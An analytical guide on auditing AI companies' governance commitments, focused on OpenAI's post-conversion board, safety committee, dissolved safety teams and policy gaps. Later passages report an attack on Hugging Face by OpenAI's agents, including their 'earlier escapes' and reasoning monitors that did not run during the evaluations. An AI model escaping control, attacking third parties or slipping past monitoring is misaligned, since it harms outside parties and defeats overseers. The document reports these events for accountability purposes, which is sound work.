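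Anthropic's main worry in February was that it might one day have to pause while less careful companies carried on. It could have kept its promise to pause, with an exception if an independent evaluator found that a competitor with weaker safeguards was within six months of catching up. Since Anthropic said this situation had not arisen, the promise would still have applied. Under the present version, Anthropic has to delay only in certain situations, and it judges for itself whether it is in one. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and could propose an outside judge there.

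A board that can rewrite a policy can also delete the policy's notice period. The rule for making changes therefore has to be in a document the board can't change alone, such as the charter or a contract. Tarn Bio's scientists need to update its testing methods as models change, so the company could keep those methods in an ordinary policy and agree in its licence from the Tarn Institute to give 60 days' notice of any revision. It would also need the university laboratory's written consent to any change that gave testers less time, an earlier version of the model or less say over the release.

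## Checking afterwards whether the commitments held

Tarn Bio could keep its licence and charter unchanged and still send the university laboratory an unfinished model, so someone has to check what the company does. A good time to check is about a year after the separation, when the company has probably released something and people still remember the old arrangements.

A board member, funder, journalist or regulator might do the checking. Each needs a baseline for comparison, ideally the parent's list of safeguards. Without that list, they can use saved copies of web pages, tax returns and contracts from before the separation.

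### Four checks

| Check | Evidence that is good enough | What a company can easily stage |
|---|---|---|
| Has the wording changed? | Dated copies of the charter, contracts and policies, from before the separation and now | A mission page that keeps the old sentence |
| Has anyone used their authority? | Minutes in which someone refused or delayed something managers wanted | A delay that managers had already decided on |
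| What happened to staff and money? | Counts made on the same date each year, with the same definition of safety work | A bigger safety team, made by renaming other jobs |
| Does conduct match the promises? | Records kept by someone the company doesn't control, about a release the checker picked | A published test of a model the company picked |

The checker reads the documents first because they show what to look for in the other three steps. A change to the charter matters more than a change to a web page, and a change to a definition can matter more than either.

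If nobody used the power to stop a decision all year, it is hard to tell why. Perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps the people holding that power never heard about the problems. It helps to ask how many decisions they reviewed as well as how many they stopped. It means little if the laboratory approved all three of Tarn Bio's models, but if it approved forty out of forty, someone should read a few of the reports.

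Tarn's safety director had six staff. Tarn Bio could announce that nine people work on safety by counting two lawyers and the customer complaints desk, so the checker should ask what each person does and who took over the work of anyone who left. The checker should also compare the safety team's departure rate with the whole company's. If a fifth of the company leaves every year, two departures in a year from a safety team of ten are normal.

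The checker examines conduct by picking one release and one accident and tracing each backward. The laboratory's log of when the model arrived is better evidence than Tarn Bio's description of its testing. A board member can ask for the minutes and a regulator can often demand them, but a journalist usually depends on court testimony, public filings and former staff.

### Five indicators for OpenAI

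In November 2025, just after OpenAI's conversion, Not For Private Gain published five indicators to track over the following year. Because the coalition chose them in advance, neither side could pick a test after seeing the result. The coalition published its follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026), in September.

| Indicator | What was publicly known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who sit on both boards take their separate duties seriously | Nothing about how they handle conflicts |
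| The nonprofit gets a new, independent director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The nonprofit gets an independent and qualified chief executive | No appointment |
| The safety committee gets proper resources | No sign of dedicated staff |
| OpenAI becomes more open | The 2024 resolution defining the committee's powers was still unpublished |

Only Christiano's appointment clearly meets its indicator. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021.

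OpenAI's nonprofit reported one employee for 2024 and made its first full-time hires in March 2026. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

That is weak evidence that the committee lacks help, since the nonprofit can borrow the company's staff without announcing it. The OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, could settle the question by publishing how many people work for the committee and for how many hours.

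### The word "safely"

In October 2026 a group of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. One of its charges is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring.

The document behind this charge is a tax form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It covers 2024, and Sam Altman signed it on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the conversion. It gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The mission line in the previous return described AI that "safely benefits humanity."

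Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in every OpenAI tax return since 2016. The word "safely" first appeared in the 2022 return, but earlier versions mentioned "safe AI technology," so the 2024 return was the first whose mission statement did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly says that "safely" was in every earlier filing, as the texts reprinted in the same article show.

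The shorter wording also predated the conversion. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the mission in those terms. Further down, the 2024 return still describes the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity." Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal."

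OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return, but this doesn't show that it weakened a binding document. The MOU, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, required the nonprofit to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that without the word it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. His concern is fair for ordinary business decisions, but the company's charter separately requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues.

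The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the same edit removed a promise to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. This may be the more important loss, because OpenAI could easily put "safely" back but could hardly tell its present investors that it doesn't need to earn a return.

### Two directors out of eleven

According to the report card, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit outside the company's board, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before its deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would have left only one director outside the company's board. But the OpenAI Foundation's announcement lists him as a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at the company, so the report card's count is correct.

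It gets the date slightly wrong. The MOU published by the California Attorney General allows one year from the conversion, which closed on October 28, 2025. Christiano's appointment came 49 days before that year ended.

The clause calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a member of the nonprofit's board) to serve only on that board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, who would have had to leave the company's board. But it could just as easily mean anyone who is a director when the year ends, in which case OpenAI complied.

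The critics' larger objection is that nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. The two directors OpenAI added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both. If the nonprofit's interests conflicted with the company's, the nine overlapping directors could outvote the other two, Christiano and safety committee chair Zico Kolter.

OpenAI says Christiano's appointment strengthens oversight by adding someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions." He also joined the safety committee, where his vote should count for more than on the full board.

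### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

His testimony is good evidence that the committee has used its authority, since he was under oath. But he gave no dates in the part the coalition quotes. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, so both delays could have happened before the conversion. It is also not known whether the committee has ever refused a release outright.

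On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a product for safety reasons, but management announced it, so it doesn't show that the committee required the delay.

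Public officials have also used some of their authority. In August, several states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to the report card, and California sued in November, though not under the MOU.

### Which safety teams are gone

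The report card's summary says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since changing its mission statement. Its longer text says the teams were dissolved over about two years, which is more accurate, since OpenAI dissolved the superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of those two teams' research.

That leaves two after the conversion. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer.

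OpenAI denies that it disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks. AInauten's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson says the team still exists and has research leaders for each subject, who all report to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

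Both accounts could describe the same reorganization. A checker should find out whether anyone below Jain still looks at a model's risks as a whole and can object to its release. The report card also says the change came right before the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times dated the change to the end of July, after the attack, so the change was probably not a cause of it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* names three leaders who have left: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety; Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead; and Josh Achiam, who had run the mission alignment team. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that number is rising or falling without a count from before the conversion that used the same definition. If it stayed at 200 while the company doubled in size, the share of staff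 working on safety would halve.

### Comparing OpenAI's conduct with its policies

OpenAI says in its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it will review and potentially update the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that the latest version was 17 months old by September 2026. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, which the wording allows.

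Another gap is harder to defend. OpenAI left the safeguards for models at the highest risk level out of its framework, to be written before any model reached that level. In August it determined that its Astra models might have reached that level in hacking ability, and the framework still lacked the safeguards. OpenAI did pause some of the work on those models until it met stricter security requirements, and it promised to update the framework. In September it paused training of its most advanced models.

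The coalition also compared the Preparedness Framework with the policy OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy California law. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input." A company can be fined for breaking the policy it files under the law, so it has a reason to promise less in that policy.

The strongest evidence on conduct came from the Hugging Face attack, because a company has no reason to stage an admission like the one OpenAI made afterward. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, but it admitted that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

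### Complied on the text, failed on the purpose

The report card concludes that OpenAI met the "minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent," and the same facts can support both judgments.

| Term of the MOU | Did OpenAI follow the text? | Did it achieve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Yes, seven weeks early | Barely: nine of eleven directors still serve both |
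| Most of the company's directors are independent | Yes, if the company's board judges them so | Doubtful: many have business ties to OpenAI |
| The committee can halt a release | Yes | Partly: it has delayed models, but perhaps not since the conversion |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Yes, the charter says so | Unknown without the minutes |

Director independence is the clearest example. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets a narrow definition of independence. But *Not For Private Gain* counted six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince, for instance, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The MOU lets the company's own board decide whether such a tie could compromise a director's judgment.

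A checker should report the two verdicts separately rather than combine them into a grade. The entry for the second director could read: "OpenAI made the appointment the agreement required, before the deadline. Nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards, so the nonprofit cannot act against the company's directors without their votes."

A commitment's purpose should come from a document written before the results were known. Otherwise, a critic can always invent a purpose that the company failed to meet. The MOU says that independent directors are meant to ensure "strong, objective oversight," so it is fair to judge them by that. It gives no purpose for the second nonprofit-only director. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement described its terms as securing "structural reform and action on safety," which offers some guidance but doesn't specify how many directors would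 be enough.

The possible responses also depend on whether a commitment's text was broken or only its purpose has failed. A court can enforce the text. If only the purpose has failed, a funder can still withhold its next grant, and an attorney general can ask for better terms the next time the company needs something from the state.

### What outsiders cannot see

Not For Private Gain tried to check twenty of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. It rated five as compliant and three as potentially noncompliant. For another eight, it found no sign of a breach but had no records to examine, so it could only presume compliance. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

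The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public, and neither is the agreement on lending staff to the nonprofit. The company's yearly public report could fill some of the gaps, but none had appeared by September, when the first was nearly due. The coalition wants the report to cover when the committee used its powers, what staff and money it had, and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing. If a report only lists grants and safety research, those questions remain unanswered.

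Outside investigators can fill other gaps. Not For Private Gain cites a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. It covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but in September the coalition still did not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the agents' earlier escapes. Anyone relying on such an investigation should ask what the investigators saw, who selected it, and which questions they left out.

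### Early signs of erosion

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Each is a reason to ask a specific question before the next release.

| Sign | Case | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A number becomes vague | Arena's promise to publish 20% of its voting data became "a fraction" | How much did you publish this year? |
| A missed deadline gets longer | Anthropic doubled a testing deadline it had missed | Did anyone outside the company agree? |
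| A second policy promises less than the first | OpenAI's 2026 framework for California | Which policy governs the next release? |
| An overseer's seat stays empty | Anthropic's trust left a board seat unfilled for months | Who casts that vote now? |
| Overseers complain about access | DeepMind Health's review panel | What did they ask for and not get? |
| A safety leader's job is split up | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Who can still object to a whole model? |
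| A new owner changes who may serve as an overseer | Magnum's term limits at Ben & Jerry's | Who has to leave, and who picks their successors? |
| A legal status ends without an announcement | xAI's benefit corporation status | What does the state register show today? |
| An outsider discovers the breach | Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI realized its models were behind it | Why did the company's own monitoring miss it? |
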